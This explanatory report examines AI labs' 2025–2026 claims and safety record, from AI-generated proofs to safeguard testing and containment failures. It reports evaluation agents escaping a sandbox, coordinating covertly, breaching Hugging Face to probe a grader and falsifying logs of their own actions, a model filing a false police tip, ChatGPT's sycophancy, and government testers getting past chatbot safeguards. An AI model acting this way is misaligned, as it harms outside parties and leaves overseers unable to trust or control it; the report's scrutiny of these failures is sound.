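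Mestre accepts that he can't prove his suspicion and that "coincidences happen". Two groups that search public data for the same kind of enzyme could easily end up running the same experiment. Anthropic could help settle the matter by publishing its exact prompts and the agents' full logs. In its report, Anthropic says the scientists gave the agents five example enzymes, but it doesn't give the wording of the instructions. For now, it seems that the specialists who study these enzymes already knew about the system, though it hadn't appeared in the published literature.

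### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each problem. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had shown that the equations do allow this.

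OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents together reached the result 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The solution is a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it speeds up, while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force, and OpenAI stated which version of the problem it had settled, so it did not overstate its claim on this point.

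Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. They had more trouble with the 166-page paper that came with it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that "the paper is not written for humans".

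A Lean check also covers less than many readers assume, because it applies only to the proof written in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave Astra a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but the proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When they asked Astra to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the corrected proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted a proof might think it had approved the original argument.

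They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One step solves an equation Nφ = F, where N is a derivative in a fixed direction, and limits the size of the solution φ in terms of F:

OpenAI's paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

OpenAI's Lean code: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest value taken by F or any of its derivatives up to order m, and C and K are constants that don't depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it requires control over one more derivative of F.

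A rough estimate suggests that the stronger version holds. F can be split into waves of frequency k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, each wave has size at most about |k|^−(m+4). Solving for φ multiplies that by at most about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|^m, which leaves at most about |k|^−3. In two dimensions, terms of that size have a finite sum. The Lean code reaches its bound with a less efficient argument.

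Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The theorem is therefore very probably true, but mathematicians still have to check the written argument in the usual way.

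OpenAI also faced complaints about credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions and "did not get an answer".

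Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI denied the allegations. In its announcement, OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. But it admits that it began its effort after hearing rumours of a breakthrough, and that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It also recognises the pair's priority on a related problem, the forced Euler equations, and points out that the two sides' proofs differ significantly. That is weak evidence of copying, but the rumours helped OpenAI decide where to look, which makes the success look less like a spontaneous achievement of the model.

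### 722 manuscripts in one day

OpenAI's next release was much larger. It published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems on 6 October and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised another fourteen, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

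Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. OpenAI corrected the record quickly and attached an explanation to each withdrawn manuscript.

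OpenAI had described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the unverified results might contain errors. According to its repository, about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The seventeen manuscripts OpenAI withdrew or revised so soon are 2.4% of the total, but that isn't an error rate, because nobody could have read most of the collection by then.

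Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. OpenAI knew how much work it was giving experts like him. Eight months earlier, when it released attempts at just ten research problems, it wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have delayed some of the publicity but spared readers a lot of doubt.

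Sutherland also complains that OpenAI has not published the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. A lab that reports only its successes makes its model look more reliable than it is, as with the private leaderboard tests described earlier. If the model solved 372 problems out of 500, it would be right most of the time, but if it tried 5,000, it failed on more than nine in ten. Even the lower success rate could be valuable to mathematics, but a customer needs to know which rate is closer to the truth. Publishing the failures would also show what kinds of problem are still too hard for the model.

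### Announcing a proof that nobody can read

On 26 October OpenAI announced a partial solution to another Millennium Prize Problem, on Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematics behind particle physics. A full solution must prove that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first part. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while five outside physicists examined the material.

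According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the five said on 10 November that they were satisfied the Lean code matched the first part of the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called the result a "very important milestone".

The committee has since released the proof. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, denies that OpenAI has solved half of the prize problem. He also objects to the company's claim to have proved the existence of "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics", which he calls "simply fraudulent", though he offers no direct evidence of an intent to deceive. His technical objection, which is easier to test, is that OpenAI's construction has no Higgs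 field, the part of the Standard Model that accounts for the masses of many particles. If he is right, the company's description is badly wrong, whatever it intended.

OpenAI asked outsiders to check the proof before publishing it, which is the kind of care that critics of the October manuscripts wanted. But it announced the result before the outsiders had finished and published the proof about a month later, so critics had little to examine in the meantime.

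Alpöge was more open about a similar problem on 20 November, when he posted a claimed proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he published the Lean code and admitted that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense". According to that article, no outsider has yet confirmed that the statement in the code matches the real conjecture. However, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists have certified the proof. The same day, he and Buckmaster posted a Navier–Stokes paper claiming that the fluid can reach infinite speed even without an outside force, which nobody outside their team has checked.

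### Expert-level claims and everyday questions

Few customers need an AI model to prove theorems about fluids. At GPT-5's launch in August 2025, Altman promised Ph.D.-level experts to users who would ask about their homework, their health or the news.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity questions about the news and assessed about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

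The 20% figure is the fairer one to compare with a promise of expertise, because an answer can be right and still cite its source badly. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, because chatbots compete with them for readers. They collected the answers shortly before GPT-5 came out, so the study doesn't measure the model Altman was praising. It does show how often comparable products went wrong on ordinary questions at about the time he made the promise. A model that can solve problems most mathematicians can't may still get last week's news wrong, and a slogan about experts encourages customers to assume it won't.

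### When an exaggeration comes true

The models have improved so fast that some inflated claims soon come true. In May 2026, seven months after Weil's post, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later presented ten more results, each of which OpenAI says solved or substantially advanced a long-standing open problem.

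This doesn't excuse the earlier claim. Someone who subscribed to ChatGPT in October 2025 because of Weil's post got GPT-5, which had not solved the ten problems. The model that disproved the conjecture still wasn't on sale in May. Weil also couldn't have known that a later model would succeed, so his claim wasn't any better founded just because it later came partly true.

Still, later success is a good reason to judge each new claim on its own evidence, even if the last one turned out badly. Bloom did this when he exposed the false claim in October and then put his name to the paper that verified the disproof in May.

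## Have labs released products before testing them properly?

In the United States, an AI company can launch a chatbot without the kind of government approval that a new medicine needs, so labs usually decide for themselves what review a launch must pass. Since there is no agreed amount of testing, the clearest evidence of carelessness would be that a lab skipped its own review, or released a product with a serious fault that it knew about or could easily have found.

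Labs review their products in private, so evidence of skipped reviews is scarce and much harder to find than evidence of faults, which anyone can test for once a product is on sale.

### GPT-4 and the safety panel

The most specific allegation about a safety review concerns events in late 2022. It appears in a *New Yorker* investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published on 6 April 2026 and described in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Farrow wrote that Altman had told OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, a board member, asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. Judging by the date, the model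 was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

If this account is right, Altman gave the directors false information about a safety review. That is serious, because a board can't oversee safety if it doesn't know which reviews have taken place. But the account doesn't show that OpenAI released features without review. The panel could have approved them in the months before the launch, or OpenAI could have left them out. The account also suggests that the panel had approved some of the less controversial features, so Altman may have been careless about the details rather than lying.

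Toner's account is stronger than most stories about what happens inside a lab because she is a named witness and had asked for the paperwork. But she was also one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, so she has a side in the dispute. The panel's records up to the day of the launch would settle most of the question.

### Did OpenAI design ChatGPT to flatter people?

A chatbot is sycophantic if it agrees with users or praises them whether or not they are right. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately introduced sycophancy as a feature in 2025 to prolong conversations, which would supply training data and sell subscriptions. The complaint bases this claim on press reports and academic studies, and cites no internal OpenAI document.

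One of its sources is a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, which found that the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is hard to interpret, because an honest assistant would also usually say yes if people mostly asked whether it could shorten an email or whether a sentence was grammatical. To measure sycophancy, a tester has to know the right answer and see whether the model abandons it under pressure. For example, the tester could submit the same faulty proof twice, saying once that a stranger wrote it and once that it is their life's work.

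The complaint's other main evidence is the case of Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school. He spent weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT, which told him that he had broken modern cryptography and, when he asked whether this was real, assured him that it was. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%. This is better evidence than the yes-to-no ratio, because Brooks's theory was nonsense. Still, his case became known because it went so badly, so we can't infer from it how often ChatGPT behaved this way with other people.

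None of this shows that OpenAI intended ChatGPT to flatter users. According to the complaint, OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly with feedback from human trainers. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training will make the model more agreeable even if nobody intends it. That would be a stronger defence against the charge of deliberate manipulation than against the charge of negligence, since a developer that trains on people's approval has good reason to check for this effect.

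A sycophantic model can do well on ordinary tests because a typical benchmark question stands alone, has a fixed answer, and doesn't come from a user defending a theory. Brooks's delusion built up over weeks. To catch that kind of sycophancy before a release, a lab would have to simulate long conversations with users who hold false beliefs and count how often the model agrees with them.

### Teenagers and patients

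Other faults were easier to find. In 2025 researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers and talked to ChatGPT about drugs, dieting and self-harm. According to the Florida complaint, ChatGPT typically gave a cursory warning and then a detailed, personalised plan. OpenAI could have run the same test cheaply before release. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the group published its findings and almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. Florida says these controls do little unless a family chooses to link its accounts, and that the free version has no way to check a user's age.

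Florida contrasts the group's findings with OpenAI posts, still online in June 2026, that assure parents ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. The group ran its test before the parental controls existed, so the test is fairly good evidence that OpenAI had let teenagers use ChatGPT without adequate safeguards, but much weaker evidence that the assurances were false in 2026.

The complaint also cites Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, who tested several chatbots and found that 90% of the time they supported a depressed teenager's idea of staying in her bedroom for a month. The complaint doesn't give separate results for ChatGPT, so the figure is better evidence about the industry than about OpenAI.

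Medical advice is harder to test. The complaint describes a randomised study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public who used AI got the diagnosis wrong as often as those who tried to work it out for themselves. In an extreme case, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A lab that had tested only the first message would have concluded that its model handled this emergency correctly.

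### One instruction in Grok's prompt

A lab can also break a product it has already tested. In July 2025, xAI's Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler content in some responses. FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate* reports that this happened after someone apparently added an instruction to Grok's system prompt, the standing text that a company places before every conversation. The instruction was to "not shy away" from certain claims, and xAI eventually removed it.

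Changing a system prompt requires no new training, so the change is quick to release and easy to test. A company can put a few hundred provocative questions to the model with and without the new text and compare the answers. That would probably have caught answers this extreme, unless they were very rare. xAI therefore seems to have either skipped this kind of check or done it badly, though that doesn't mean anyone at the company wanted the result.

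The General Services Administration, which buys technology for US government agencies, has developed a check of this kind. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that his staff first test a model with no system prompt, then with an ordinary one, and then with a "negative" one. They also want to find out whether models perform as companies have advertised to agencies. Because the agency approves whole families of models, it can't rule out problems caused by a system prompt that a company writes later, but testing with a negative prompt gives it some idea of how badly the model could behave.

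In the same month as the antisemitic answers, xAI announced that it was working with the agency to offer its models to the government. House Democrats soon wrote to ask for more information.

### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, covertly tested the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. This was broader than most safeguard tests, which cover one company's product, but it did not include a Meta product. GAO published the results that November in *Artificial Intelligence*.

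Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the Government Accountability Office how people could misuse commercial AI. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes the design. Investigators used survey and web traffic data to choose four widely used American platforms. They randomly assigned two to a scenario involving an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They ran one test on each platform and did not tell the developers, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

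The tests triggered safeguards on every platform, such as refusals, removed information or account suspensions. The investigators got past them with what GAO calls common techniques. They obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack in less than 12 hours on each platform. They checked this information through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged the resulting plans "largely viable". GAO does not reveal which platform produced which plan, and it withholds the prompts to prevent copying.

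The investigators put the plans together from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, as MeriTalk explains, though some headlines implied that the chatbots had written the plans on their own. The answers also contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a proposed date that did not match any scheduled event. The investigators did not test every instruction, and they assessed whether the information could help with planning, a lower bar than whether an attack would succeed.

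Four tests are too few to estimate how often the safeguards fail. If a team like GAO's could defeat a typical platform's safeguards only 47% of the time, it would still succeed on all four platforms about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). So, by the usual statistical standard, four successes rule out only failure rates below about 47%. One test per platform is also too few to rank the platforms, particularly when the scenarios differed. GAO agreed with Anthropic on both points. But GAO did defeat each platform's safeguards once, which is enough to show that they can fail.

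GAO's claim about speed is weaker. Its summary says that the platforms turned existing information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". Anthropic questioned whether the tests showed any advantage over ordinary internet searches. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring a speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. It therefore did not measure the "weeks or months". A fair comparison would give the same task to two similar teams, one with a chatbot and one with only a search engine. The medical study by Bean and colleagues had a comparison group, and the people using AI did no better.

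### How the companies answered

OpenAI and Google both objected that the tests used older models. An OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News, "We rigorously test our safeguards internally and with external experts", and said the company had made considerable safety improvements since then, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). OpenAI also complained that GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators supplied. GAO referred OpenAI to the report's methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided usable information.

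After objecting, OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses under review on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company has verified this. Replaying old requests also tends to make a new model look safer than it is, because it doesn't capture how a person who meets a refusal can try a different approach. Letting the same investigators test the new model freely would be fairer.

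Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that SpaceXAI, as Grok's developer is now called, said it had improved "every layer" of its technology since the tests. Anthropic asked for more detail so it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic also did not dispute that a determined tester willing to mislead a model can get harmful content out of it.

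Anthropic's concession changes what the tests can prove. If a lab knows that a determined person can beat its safeguards, a successful attack doesn't show that it tested poorly. The lab may have tried the same common techniques before launch, seen them work, and released the model anyway because the information was already available elsewhere and the product was valuable to everyone else. That can be reasonable if the lab is frank about it. GAO's Kevin Walsh has told the public that "these products are not fully in the control of the companies" that run them.

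### Is it right to learn from real users?

The labs generally defend releasing imperfect products as part of iterative deployment. Under this policy, a lab releases gradually stronger models and learns from how people use each one before releasing the next.

There is a good statistical argument for it. Suppose a model fails dangerously in a fraction p of conversations. If a lab tests n conversations of the same kind, the chance that it sees no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring that chance below 5%, the lab has to test at least about 3/p conversations. The table compares this number with the number of failures that would occur each day if customers had 10 million conversations a day with the model.

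| Failure rate | Test conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Failures per day in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 10 |

Any serious lab can run 300 tests, and automation makes 30,000 realistic. Three million is much harder, especially since a person or another model has to judge each answer. The test conversations also have to resemble real ones, and few testers would think to spend weeks insisting that they had broken modern cryptography. Rare or strange failures may only be found once people use the product.

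This argument supports a gradual release more than a sudden one. If the lab needs a week to notice and fix the failure that happens once in a million conversations, about 70 people will encounter it in that week if every customer has the model, compared with an average of 0.7 if only 1% of customers have it. With the smaller release, the lab waits perhaps ten days instead of a few hours to see its first failure, and a lab racing its rivals may not want to wait that long.

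Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now regrets helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. In remarks the newsletter thezvi quotes, he accepts that labs should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but he objects to releasing products with "already-known" flaws, which he thinks speeds up shipping without speeding up learning. He thinks the term ended up "giving license to sloppiness", and he says the problem isn't confined to OpenAI.

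His distinction is good but can be hard to apply. A lab may know that a flaw exists without knowing how often it will occur or how much harm it will do, and it can learn both from real use. The teenage test is an easy case, because a handful of conversations would have shown OpenAI that the problem existed and was common. The bypass techniques that GAO used are harder to classify. Labs knew they worked, but could learn from real use how many people try them and why.

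A lab learns from real use only about the failures it notices. Brooks used ChatGPT heavily for weeks and upgraded to a paid subscription when the chatbot told him his theory required it. In OpenAI's usage figures, he would have looked like a satisfied customer. GAO's tests give some idea of how well companies notice deliberate misuse. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

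An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied to Brundage that iterative deployment had been "a massive success". Roon argued that if making models much more capable has now become too dangerous, the industry will have learned that through iterative deployment. That is partly true, since public use has exposed many faults that laboratory tests missed. But the most alarming failure of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, happened during an internal test, so the lab could learn from it without relying on paying customers.

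The policy also depends on each mistake being small enough to recover from. A lab can quickly withdraw a rude chatbot, but if a model helps someone carry out an attack, what the lab learns comes too late to help the victims. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's major launches before he resigned, wants frontier labs to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human error can't cause a disaster. As far as he knows, he never met a colleague in his three and a half years at OpenAI who had worked on aircraft or reactor safety.

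Robinson regards this as a new need, because today's models are far more capable than those of even six months earlier. Thezvi disagrees, and argues that labs should have been preparing for stronger models all along. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". He wrote that practices that worked for the models of 2025 are no longer enough to prevent serious incidents, and that every organisation in the field needs to improve.

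## Did carelessness cause the containment failures of 2026, and were they reported promptly?

A containment failure happens when a model acts outside the environment or permissions its developer set, either during testing or in use inside a lab. Most of the 2026 cases involved agents, models that work through long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. The labs were training or testing these agents, so they can't blame unpredictable customers. The outsiders whose systems the agents reached had not agreed to take part.

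The attack on Hugging Face is the best documented case, because OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published a long report about it on 26 August 2026.

### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI explains in its technical report that it was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find a security flaw in software and use it to break in. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep agents off the internet. It had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, to measure the most the models could do. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. The internal model did most of the damage. OpenAI had no plans to release that model, so *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania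 Office of Attorney General, appears to be wrong in stating that the company "released" an experimental model in July.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a server that supplied them with software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

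Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use didn't allow a break-in. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 are 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board.

On 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in the server to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face using flaws in its systems and login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed. They ran commands on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from controlling one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

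OpenAI's report says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR's concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out the answers the scorer would accept, but their written reasoning shows that they expected it to check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built any such check. If METR is right, the agents attacked a company to get around a check that didn't exist, and keeping the solutions off the internet would not have prevented the attack.

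### The warnings OpenAI missed

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report describes warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't say that anyone stopped them. The same day, agents in another research run used exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face's site. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the July attack.

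On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents' activity overloaded the server, and it went down late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it, blocked the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to the software's developer. OpenAI resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

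OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" and stresses that the agents used previously unknown flaws. That is a fair defence of the server's original design, because nobody can block a flaw they don't know exists. The on-call team also has some excuse for its decision in June, because signs of hacking are easy to dismiss during a hacking test.

By 5 July that excuse was much weaker. Besides attacking their assigned targets, the agents had taken over one of OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI could see that agents which had got out before might try again, even without predicting the next flaw. Yet it restarted the tests two days later, and the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board, which responders had identified on 27 June.

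OpenAI also had a suitable safeguard, automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, that it wasn't using here. It had concentrated that monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents instead of research runs. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, and OpenAI has improved the monitoring since July, but the company is still conceding that a practical precaution would probably have worked.

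By OpenAI's own account, carelessness contributed to the attack. The strongest evidence is the decision to restart the tests before anyone understood how the agents were cooperating. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI over its failure to secure and monitor its tests, goes further. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth before safety. The warnings support his claim that the attack was predictable, but he would need evidence of why staff made these decisions to show that a culture of growth was to blame, and the technical report doesn't supply it.

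### What the outside investigators could check

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The team had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, far too much to read, so it relied heavily on other AI agents for the analysis. It warns that the agents it used are often unreliable.

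OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in influenced some of its drafting and editing choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

The investigation's scope is a bigger limitation. Nearly all the transcripts the team reviewed date from 7 July or later. The terms also excluded the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. METR could therefore examine what the agents did, but the evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew in May, June and early July comes from OpenAI alone. The failures OpenAI admits are probably real, since it had no reason to invent them, but it may have left others out.

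The two reports also appear to conflict on whether agents falsified records of their own actions. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found successful falsification, all of it small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Both could be right if they are referring to different records. OpenAI should explain the difference, because it relies on such records to investigate itself.

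METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. These would examine whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model on 25 July. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its systems, as it explained when describing its preparations for releasing Astra. High-risk tests must now run behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that a single unknown flaw shouldn't be enough to let agents out.

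The most important change may be to how OpenAI handles alarms. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors detect worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the on-call team let the test continue because it saw no need to stop. OpenAI would now expect the team to pause the test unless it could establish in that time that the alarm was false.

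Several of the other measures are unfinished, including a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alarm.

OpenAI also says the versions of its models that customers use are much less likely to behave this way. In preliminary experiments, its standard coding software and instructions cut the rate of attacks on outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the rate under test conditions. This offers customers some reassurance, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without those protections.

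### How long did the labs take to tell people?

How long a lab takes to tell people about a failure after noticing it is better evidence of its openness than how long it takes to notice, which is a sign of how good its monitoring is. The table separates the two where the dates are known. Dates are in 2026 unless stated, and a dash means the accounts cited in this section give no date.

| Case | Event | Lab learned | Affected party told | Public told | Event to public | Who revealed it |
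|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days | Hugging Face revealed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI revealed its own role |
| OpenAI: posts on a German wiki | Spring | — | — | 4 September | More than two months | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI: file put online so a model could cite it | October 2025 | 25 May | — | 16 September | More than ten months | OpenAI |
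| OpenAI: use of an exposed access key | — | 25 May | — | 16 September | At least 114 days | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: three organisations breached | From April | — | — | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: false tip to police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 83 days | Anthropic and the police |

Once OpenAI knew its role in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed it quickly, but it had little choice. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them while dealing with the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so it could probably have traced the attack to OpenAI before long. OpenAI (2026) then announced the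 news under a headline that the two companies "partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which does not make clear that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

The wiki case is a better test of openness, and OpenAI did badly on it. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a wiki for German software developers that had had about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI officials had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report cited in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

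OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the episode because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. The first reason relies on a narrow definition, since agents had still taken over a stranger's website. The second might justify leaving the episode out of a research paper, but a general report about similar behaviour doesn't tell the wiki's owner what happened. OpenAI still hadn't disclosed the episode when it published its detailed account of the Hugging Face attack in August, so readers could easily have underestimated how often its agents had reached other people's systems.

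The Business Times adds that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents besides the wiki one, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had reported them.

Anthropic was slow to report the failures mostly because it didn't notice them. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description in the area". The site's spam filter caught the message before it reached investigators.

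Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had submitted a false homicide tip, another nine to tell the police and two more to tell the public, going by the dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The 72 days suggest poor monitoring of an automated test. The nine days are harder to excuse, because Anthropic already knew that its model had invented a witness statement in a murder case and could have warned the police with a phone call.

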